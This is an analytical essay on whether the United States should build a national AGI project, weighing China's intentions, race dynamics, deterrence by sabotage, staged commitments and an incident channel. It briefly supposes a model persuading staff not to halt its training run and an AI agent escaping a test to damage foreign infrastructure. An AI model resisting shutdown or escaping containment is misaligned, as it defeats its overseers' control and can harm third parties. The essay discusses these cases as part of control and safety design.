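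Smaller precautions would cause much less delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates having ten times as much compute with being one to two years ahead, and estimates that the safety rules under discussion in late 2025 would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training. At that rate, the rules would set the United States back about three to six days. Only a long pause requires a long lead, which a project that gained two years could provide.

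The leader would then have to pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is that the leader stops to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China. A government that didn't take the risk seriously would probably use a two-year lead to go faster, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be safe.

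### Mistakes that can't be undone

A government that doesn't start a needed project can still do so later, but the project will have less time to work. If Aschenbrenner is right that a country months behind could stay behind for good, the project may start too late. But the Center for a New American Security recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which would make sense only if the US could recover from losing the race.

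A government can cancel a project that turns out to be needless, but China may not cancel its response to the project, and nobody could undo a catastrophic accident. Cancelling is also harder than it sounds. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as an option that each side can exercise by deploying it. Whoever deploys first pays a cost it can't recover and gets nearly all the benefit if the AI does what its makers want, but everyone suffers if it doesn't. A company with an option like this would normally wait if it expected to learn something useful, because it can invest later but can't take an investment back. The fear that a rival will go first is a reason to move sooner, and that fear depends on what each side believes about the other.

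Since both mistakes could be permanent, "better safe than sorry" is no help in choosing between them.

### What better information is worth

Suppose that China would react to a project and that US officials think there is a 50% chance that Beijing is pushing. Building straight away has an expected result of −1, so they shouldn't build. If they could find out what Beijing was doing, they would build only when needed, for an expected gain of 1. The information would therefore be worth twice the project's budget. Even a source that was right 80% of the time would be worth 0.4, almost as much as the budget.

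The same information would be worth only 0.25 if China wouldn't react, because a project would be a good bet anyway. It would be worth nothing if the project were so risky that the officials should reject it in every case. They would then do better to study how to make the project safer.

Waiting, however, could make the project less effective. Officials who are 80% sure that Beijing is pushing can expect a gain of 0.8 from building now. Suppose that in a year they would know for certain. If the delayed project cut China's chance by 28% instead of 30%, waiting would be better, with an expected gain of about 1. If it cut China's chance by 25%, the expected gain from waiting would be only 0.2, and they should build now.

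A year might not be enough to find out, given how long American analysts took to correct their mistaken belief in a missile gap. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. Even so, officials can probably learn about China's capabilities faster than its intent, and capabilities often matter more to the decision. The Center for a New American Security recommends a technically sophisticated system for tracking what goes into AGI and when models pass important thresholds.

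The United States might also gain if China knew more about American work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that breaks an agreement not to race. Its chance of winning may be close to 50% if the other side notices quickly, but could be much higher if it builds up a lead before being noticed. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when each side can hide its progress for a while. A secret US project would therefore give China more reason to fear that the United States was building up a lead.

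### Are the numbers only guesses?

Small changes in the model's inputs can reverse its result. The analyst who thinks a push is 80% likely puts p at 26%, above the 23% threshold, and so supports a project. If the project cut China's chance by 27% instead of 30%, the threshold would be 26.5% and the analyst should oppose it. Nobody can tell 27% from 30% in advance, so the model can't show whether the United States should build a project.

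Anyone who recommends a national AGI project is assuming that it would reduce China's chance of reaching AGI first by enough to outweigh the added danger and China's reaction. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made that assumption in 2024 without discussing the size of any of the three. A supporter and an opponent of a project could argue about Xi's speeches without noticing that they actually disagree about whether China would react to it.

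The added accident risk should be included even when its size is uncertain, because leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 10%, the calculation should use the average, 6.5%. If China reacts to the project, the threshold is then 35%, which is too high for a project to be worthwhile even if Beijing is certain to push for AGI.

A more serious objection is that the model compares a project only with no project. Better security at the labs might provide part of the same benefit with less risk of an accident and less provocation. The case for a project would then depend only on the benefit it added beyond that.

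To avoid false precision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to treat the numbers in their tables only as a ranking of outcomes. In the table they present before considering the benefits of cooperation, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer clearly the best choice. But if the rival races with probability q, racing is worth 3 − 2q and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so racing is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will race.

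They avoid this result by arguing that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race. With the numbers in that table, holding back is better only if American racing would make Chinese racing more than one and a half times as likely, and a ranking alone can't show whether it would.

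## Would a US project start the race it fears?

Scholars of international relations have long worried that one country's racing could cause another's. In a security dilemma, a state acts to make itself safer, a rival sees this as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe, even if neither wanted a fight.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An American AGI project would probably meet both conditions. Its supporters expect AGI to give its first owner a decisive advantage, which would favour attack. And an official in Beijing looking at satellite pictures of a secret American data centre couldn't tell whether it was meant to deter China or disarm it.

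### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

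A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts its precautions until the added risk of cutting further would outweigh the benefit.

When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
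|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about capabilities raises the danger because teams learn from it when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety. When all the teams' capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by only 0.2, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

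However, making everything public can lower the risk when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everything is public and 78% if each team knows only its own capability.

This result is weaker evidence against watching China's progress closely than it seems, because the teams in the model are already racing and can't agree to stop. Information can only change how recklessly they race. It is much more useful to a government that is still deciding whether to race, or checking whether a rival is keeping a promise. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

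Merging the American labs would leave fewer teams, which usually lowers the risk in the model, but a national project might also increase enmity (e), which raises it. If everyone's progress were public, replacing five companies at e = 0.5 with two national projects at e = 1 would barely change the risk (45% before, 42% after). If the companies had started at e = 0.25, the risk would rise from 27% to 42%. A merger therefore helps only if it doesn't turn a commercial rivalry into a much more hostile one between states.

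Since every team in the model races by assumption, it can't show whether a US project would draw China in.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from two assumptions held by people who want the US to race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. The paper argues that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

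If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop a US project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. If they could steal the results instead, they might not need to attack, but then the project wouldn't give the United States much of a lead. Better security would therefore protect the American lead while making an attack more likely.

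Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then, they say, the United States has no reason to race.
- Washington might hide the project. But its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win, and so see no need to attack. But then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

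They also argue that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve so quickly that nobody could catch up, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of such an AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner, who accepts the first assumption and expects China to recognise the stakes in time. It is weaker against someone who wants AGI mainly for economic growth. The second assumption also fits poorly with the evidence on China. If Xi Jinping doubts that superintelligence is close, he won't attack American data centres to prevent it.

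Katzke and Futerman are too quick to reply that the United States would have no reason to race if China were not racing. A Chinese company could reach superintelligence without China's leaders having planned it, and Beijing could change its mind faster than Washington could build a project.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

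A US project might also persuade China's leaders that AGI is worth racing for. Chinese officials can dismiss an American chief executive who says AGI is coming, because he has something to sell. They would find it harder to dismiss a US government that was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI.

### When restraint pays

Supporters of racing usually treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion once they count the benefits of cooperation.

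The table shows one country's payoff in each outcome. The last column, calculated from those payoffs, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of holding back is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never high enough |
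| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own view | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the two sides disagree about the value of mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise it from 3 to 5, partly because they expect the two countries to work together on safety. If the countries only refrained from racing and didn't cooperate otherwise, restraint wouldn't be the better option.

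Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cares only about survival could still decide to race. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will build it. But if American restraint would cut China's chance to 5%, they should hold back. Their choice depends on how China would react, as in the simple model of a US project, where g stands for that reaction.

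Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing would make a rival more likely to race, because the rival might conclude that it had to race to avoid being dominated or might lose hope of mutual restraint. Both are plausible, but the paper includes no measurement of either.

They also argued in 2025 that no race had started, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. This evidence is weaker now. Chinese state investors have bought stakes in DeepSeek, Beijing limits senior researchers' travel, and the commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Anyone making the same argument today would have to explain these developments, although they don't prove that China is racing.

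### The case for going ahead

Supporters of a US project can accept this theory and still reply that China is already competing. Xi told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI without waiting for an American AGI project. If Beijing is going to push for AGI anyway, the United States can't provoke it into starting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty unrealistic.

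Competition between companies would also continue without a project. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer even though they cannot slow it. American companies are already spending enough to give Chinese planners ample reason to worry about American AI.

But a government project would differ from private investment in ways that Beijing would notice. Under the USCC's 2024 proposal, the defence secretary would have given AI developers' orders the highest military priority. Chinese companies also learn a lot from American companies' public models, and they would learn much less from a secret project.

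Supporters also fear that China would exploit American restraint. In every row of the table above, a country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. The best historical example is biological weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States gave up its own. But American disinformation about a continuing US programme may have made the Soviet one worse, so the example also supports opponents.

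Supporters also make two arguments about safety. The first is that slowing AI down would slow safety research too, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubled the speed of AI progress, researchers would have half as long with each generation of models. A lab could make up for this by moving more people and chips to safety research, but a lab in a race has a strong reason to move them away from it. Better technical safety methods also wouldn't stop a war or keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

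The second argument is that a large lead would give Washington time to be careful and bargaining power. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal. Once it was clear the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner hopes the deal would also prevent "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

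The United States would make its offer just when China had the most reason to attack. China would also have the least reason to trust an American promise then, because nobody could make the United States keep it afterwards. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the plan requires China not to start a war before the offer is made. A lead could be useful for safety, which is a reason to want one, but that doesn't show that China would let the United States have it.

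### How China has reacted so far

China's official response to the "super intelligence" measures was mild. On 26 September 2026, four days after President Trump announced the new name, China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording and "attaches importance" to it (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The ministry was responding to the announcement, as Trump had not yet signed the order. The same day, the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

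The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported this without comment in *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force, which coordinates federal work on AI and the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. Nothing in that description is about building AGI, so Beijing had little to react to.

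Chinese experts disagreed about what the measures meant. Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect*, argued that a new name wouldn't solve AI's economic problems, such as the failure of huge American investments to raise productivity much outside the technology industry. If he thinks most of that money was wasted, he is unlikely to recommend that China spend the same way.

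Mei Yang's *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026) takes the measures much more seriously. It recognises that, despite the name, real superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but still concludes that the United States is turning AI from an industry into a project of national strategic competition. It compares the force to the groups that Chinese leaders set up to make ministries work together on a priority. Mei Yang expects the advantage to go to whichever country first turns its strength in AI into national power.

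Washington set up a coordinating committee, and Mei Yang, an analyst in China, interpreted it as a step towards mobilisation. A security dilemma can begin this way. The committee's Chinese name may encourage that interpretation, since it uses *budui*, a word for military units. But this is one analyst's article rather than policy, and Mei Yang also expects the two countries to cooperate on some risks.

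Chinese state media have an interest in blaming Washington. On 14 September, before any of these measures, the state-run *Global Times* published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts urging the United States to stop thinking of AI as a contest with one winner. The experts may well have meant it, but a government racing in secret would gladly publish the same advice.

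Beijing's plans are a better guide to how China would respond to a US project than its commentators are. The USCC called for an AGI project in November 2024, and in April 2025 Xi asked for a concentrated effort on chips and basic software, not AGI. The first version of China's five-year plan didn't mention AGI either. President Trump then ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and the second version of the plan, which came out after that, included AGI.

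The timing is consistent with Beijing reacting to the Genesis Mission. But the second version was also much more detailed, and AGI had already become a bigger subject in China after DeepSeek's success and Alibaba's talk of superintelligence. If Beijing was reacting, the reaction amounted to only half a sentence about "exploring" AGI.

Chinese leaders seem to have reacted more strongly to what American companies have achieved. The State Council's 2017 plan came soon after AlphaGo's victory, though officials had probably begun drafting it before the match, and the Politburo first mentioned general AI soon after ChatGPT's release. An American project might therefore alarm Beijing more with an impressive result than with its launch.

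### Did export controls speed up China's chip programme?

Export controls are the best available test of how China reacts to American pressure, because they have done China some harm and Washington has kept most of them in place for years.

American restrictions didn't create China's chip programme, but its funding grew after they were imposed. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019. Beijing then raised about 204 billion yuan for a second round in 2019 and 344 billion for a third in 2024.

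These figures suggest that American pressure enlarged a programme that was already growing, though the fund would probably have grown anyway as chips became more important. The controls also helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, because Chinese AI companies had little reason to settle for Huawei's chips when they could buy as many of Nvidia's as they wanted.

Beijing kept limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington approved their sale, so easing US pressure didn't end China's reaction. If China reacted to a US AGI project in the same way, cancelling the project might not end that reaction either.

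The export controls may have made China try harder and still left it with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, because Washington also restricts chipmaking equipment. A US AGI project would give China a similar reason to try harder, but wouldn't by itself deprive it of any resources.

The comparison with chips may exaggerate how China would respond to a US AGI project. China needs chips for its phones, cars and weapons, so making its own is useful whatever the US does. But a Chinese national push for AGI would take chips and engineers away from uses that Beijing cares about more.

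### How large would the reaction be?

The evidence suggests that American actions can increase Chinese effort, but it doesn't show by how much. In the model of a US project, an analyst who thinks Beijing is 80% likely to push for AGI should support the project unless it would raise China's chance of reaching AGI first by more than about six percentage points. For an analyst who thinks a push is only 20% likely, the limit is about one point. Nobody can tell from a foreign ministry statement or the size of a chip fund whether a US project would raise China's chance by one point or six.

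China's mild reactions so far also offer little reassurance, because the United States hasn't started an AGI project. China has had to react only to a recommendation that Congress didn't adopt, a science programme, a new name and a coordinating committee. A project that brought the best American labs under military priority orders and hid their work would be far more alarming. China might also keep its response secret, at least at first.

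Americans could measure the reaction directly only by starting a project, and by then they would already have provoked it.

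## Policies that hold up whether or not China is racing

Some AI policies would be worth having even if Beijing had no interest in AGI, while others make sense only if China might build it first. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure of its intentions, so it is sensible to start with policies that don't depend on them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases a US strategy on this idea. Its goals are to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep US leaders' options open, rather than to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. That means making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The Chinese military is buying AI whether or not anyone in Beijing wants AGI, so these preparations would be useful either way.

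The policies in this table run from those that depend least on the assessment of China to those that depend most.

| Policy | If China is racing | If China isn't racing |
|---|---|---|
| Better security at US labs | Protects the American lead | Still keeps models from criminals and other states |
| Publicly funded safety research | Useful, though labs may be in too much of a hurry to apply it | Useful, with more time to apply it |
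| Tracking Chinese AI | Gives warning | Helps prevent a needless project |
| Talks and an incident channel | Lower the risk of war by accident | Also make a race less likely to start |
| A national AGI project | Could be worth the danger | Probably does more harm than good |
| Threats to sabotage Chinese AI | Might deter China, or start a war | Give China a reason to race |

### Reasons for a project that don't need a rival

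A company can't recall a stolen model, and China isn't the only possible thief. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. The government could help the labs without merging them, as it already does for private companies that guard military secrets. It could vet the labs' staff, share intelligence about threats and pay for more secure data centres. A single national project would leave fewer buildings to guard, but one successful spy could then steal everything.

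Another reason for a national project is that a technology this dangerous shouldn't be under the control of a few unelected chief executives. This is a good argument for public authority over AI, but the government can have that authority without building AI. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission control of nuclear materials and reactors, and in 1954 it let private companies own reactors under licence. A regulator with the power to stop a training run would address most of this concern. A national project would also create a new danger by giving a president and a few officials control of AGI.

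The best argument for a full project is that it could be safer. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single government project could set one standard for when to pause, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. But a law that applied to every American lab could do the same, and neither would remove the fear of being overtaken by China. If China is racing, the project's leaders would be under much the same pressure as the companies are now. So even this argument depends partly on whether China is racing.

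Safety research needs money, computing power and access to the strongest models. The government could provide all three to outside researchers for a small fraction of the cost of a megaproject.

These reasons justify smaller measures, but not a megaproject, at least until the government has tried those measures. If they failed and AGI looked too dangerous for any company to build, a public project might be the only acceptable way to build it, but the same danger would be a reason to build it slowly.

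### Preparing now and expanding later

Under a staged commitment, the government prepares for a project now but starts it only if it sees signs it has named in advance. The preparations could include better security at the labs, draft contracts, sites with enough electricity and a team to assess Chinese AI. Most of these would be useful even if the project never started.

The experts in the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) favoured early planning because forecasters now expect AGI sooner. They also warned against treating competition with China as a simple race. Rather than the vague term "AGI", they preferred policy triggers based on what AI can do, such as automating much of research or working alone for long periods.

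As an example, take the analyst who thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is pushing for AGI. In the middle version of the earlier model, where China reacts to a US project, that chance would have to reach 67% to justify one. The government might choose these triggers:

| Trigger | What it changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing orders its leading labs to stop publishing research and releasing models | The chance of a push rises from 20% to 33% | Gather more intelligence and raise the matter in talks |
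| The state takes 100,000 advanced chips from companies for one training programme | The chance of a push rises from 20% to 71% | Tighten chip controls and start the first stage of a project |
| A Chinese model comes within two months of the best US model on private tests | China's chance of arriving first rises from 14% to 24% | Look for theft and fix any leak; start a project only if Beijing is also pooling chips |

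The numbers are illustrative. In this example, an order to stop publishing is only twice as likely if Beijing is pushing for AGI as if it isn't, because a government might also give that order to prevent misuse or protect trade secrets. Taking chips from companies is harder to explain in other ways, so it is ten times as likely if Beijing is pushing for AGI as if it isn't.

The test result is weak evidence about intent. The example assumes that the result adds ten percentage points to China's chance of arriving first, with or without a national push. The new figure of 24% is just above the 23% threshold, but that margin is too small on its own to justify a project. If theft explained the result, the government would need to fix security first.

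If Beijing pooled chips and a Chinese AI model also came that close, China's chance of arriving first would be about 34%. That would justify the project in the middle version of the model but not in the riskier version, where the threshold was 47%. The government would still have to show that its project was reasonably safe.

None of these triggers tests whether arriving first would bring lasting dominance. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a future AI crisis in which participants wanted a quick way to judge that. Nobody has a reliable one, so a government could respond correctly to every sign from China and still build a project it didn't need.

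If China is racing, a staged plan slows the United States somewhat, and a well-hidden Chinese programme might not set off the triggers. If China isn't racing, the plan avoids most of the expense, danger and provocation of a project. Officials who already want a project may also be tempted to count an ambiguous sign as a trigger. To make that harder, they should write down beforehand what evidence they would accept and what would make them stop, a rule General Groves did not have in November 1944.

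### A project designed to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper, based partly on interviews with experts, describes how to make a centralised US AGI project less dangerous if the government goes ahead with one. She takes no position on whether it should.

The part most relevant to China is an intelligence unit that would be strictly separate from the people building AGI, because builders who wanted to go faster would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. The unit, perhaps an office in the Defense Department, would monitor the electricity use of Chinese data centres, track chip smuggling and keep lists of the most important labs and researchers.

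Hastings-Woodhouse bases this partly on the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later believed that mistaken assessments of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. For example, they had accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

Separation removes only one source of error. An intelligence unit can also get a larger budget by finding a larger threat, and even analysts with little to gain were badly wrong about the missile gap. Accurate intelligence helps only if it changes what the project does. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a board of civilian technical experts could stop the project for safety reasons, but the board isn't supposed to make geopolitical decisions. If the intelligence unit found that China wasn't racing, it isn't clear that anyone would have to slow the project down.

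The unit would also write detailed plans for at least five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. If the United States paused because its AI had become too dangerous, it would tell China, ideally with evidence China could check, and seek a treaty.

The design lets even junior technical staff halt a training run, but a longer pause needs approval from someone more senior. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't talk them out of it. A foreign spy on the staff could abuse the ability to halt runs, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a version where staff can only request a pause.

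A supermajority of the board would have to approve the project's continuing at several points, including before it began training a model and before it used the model internally. Each time, the technical staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet provide such evidence for models much stronger than today's, so following the rules would delay AGI.

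That delay would do the United States little harm unless China is racing. In that case, it could use up the American lead, and the project's leaders would be tempted to waive the rules when they mattered most.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design includes an Energy Department laboratory that would be worthwhile even without a national project. It would develop ways of checking whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI, and it could work outside the secret project and cooperate with other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. Better verification might make a deal possible if China is racing, and could help reassure both sides if it isn't.

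### Preparing for a Chinese AGI

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers four interpretations of China's AGI effort in "Superpowers and AGI", an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He concludes that the truth is a messy mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it isn't the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

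Stokes then assumes, for the sake of argument, that AGI is imminent or already exists. He describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He admits that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI doesn't arrive at a clear moment that outsiders can observe. That possibility is a serious problem for any plan that depends on knowing when China is on the verge of AGI.

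None of his nine recommendations is a national AGI project. Several would be sensible whatever China is doing, such as balancing near-term and long-term investments in AI, putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China, and helping society cope with AGI's effects. The most controversial is a practice scenario in which officials would work out when and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI.

News stories concentrated on military strikes, with headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a country that was behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes, who is asking for plans rather than an attack, also discusses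 bombing data centres, possibly before China has AGI. According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". The Taiwanese news outlet SETN reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* that Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, threatened that China would answer such a strike by firing missiles at the American mainland. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but it is hard to imagine China not retaliating at all.

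Hartung's objection is especially strong if China isn't racing, because the United States could start a war over a data centre that was only running chatbots. Stokes does want officials to work out what intelligence they would need before taking such extreme measures. That is useful whether or not China is racing, since officials may discover that they could never get the intelligence.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

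In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a general theory of such attacks. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, so they will stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or even strikes on its chips and power supply.

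Hendrycks and his co-authors think such sabotage is easy enough that each superpower can already deter the other from trying to dominate through AI. An attacker could start by secretly spoiling a training run and use force only if that failed. Like Katzke and Futerman's argument, this theory counts against a US megaproject, since China could sabotage it.

Nuclear deterrence is simpler in one way, because a country threatens to respond to an attack that has already happened, which is easy to detect. To deter by sabotage, a country must attack before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of how close the rival is. American estimates of Soviet weapons were sometimes wrong by years, and a similar mistake here could lead to an unnecessary attack or one that came too late. Sabotage also leaves the rival's researchers and their ideas intact, so the attacker might have to keep repeating it.

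Nuclear deterrence was also less safe than the absence of nuclear war suggests. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide for himself that it was a false alarm.

Even if sabotage deterred both countries, they might be worse off than if they cooperated. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game that the United States and China play once. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each has a reason to sabotage the other, so both do. In reality they deal with each other repeatedly and can reward each other's restraint, so cooperation has a better chance than in a single game.

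If China is racing and takes American threats against its data centres seriously, deterrence might slow both countries down, at some risk of war. If China isn't racing because its leaders doubt that superintelligence is close, there is nothing to deter, and the threats could persuade those leaders to take superintelligence more seriously.

### Talking to Beijing

The two governments discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the discussions "candid, in-depth and constructive". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The two countries then agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to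 set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese State Council statement that calls it the "AI Dialogue". A more serious problem is that the White House didn't define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

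On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether they settled either question.

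An incident channel could be useful even during a race. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could help prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, during a nuclear arms race, and used it in the Middle East war of 1967.

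But a country in a race would have reasons not to use the channel. Reporting an accident could reveal what its AI can do, and the other side might not believe a reassuring message. The two governments could make reporting easier by first defining an incident narrowly, for example as an AI system getting into another country's computers without its developer's permission.

An agreement to limit AI development depends much more on China's intentions. If neither government is racing, each gives up little by promising not to. If China is racing, the United States would need a way to check that China was keeping its promise, and none is ready yet. A prompt Chinese report of an embarrassing accident would be some evidence that Beijing wasn't secretly racing, though Beijing might also report a small accident to hide a larger programme.
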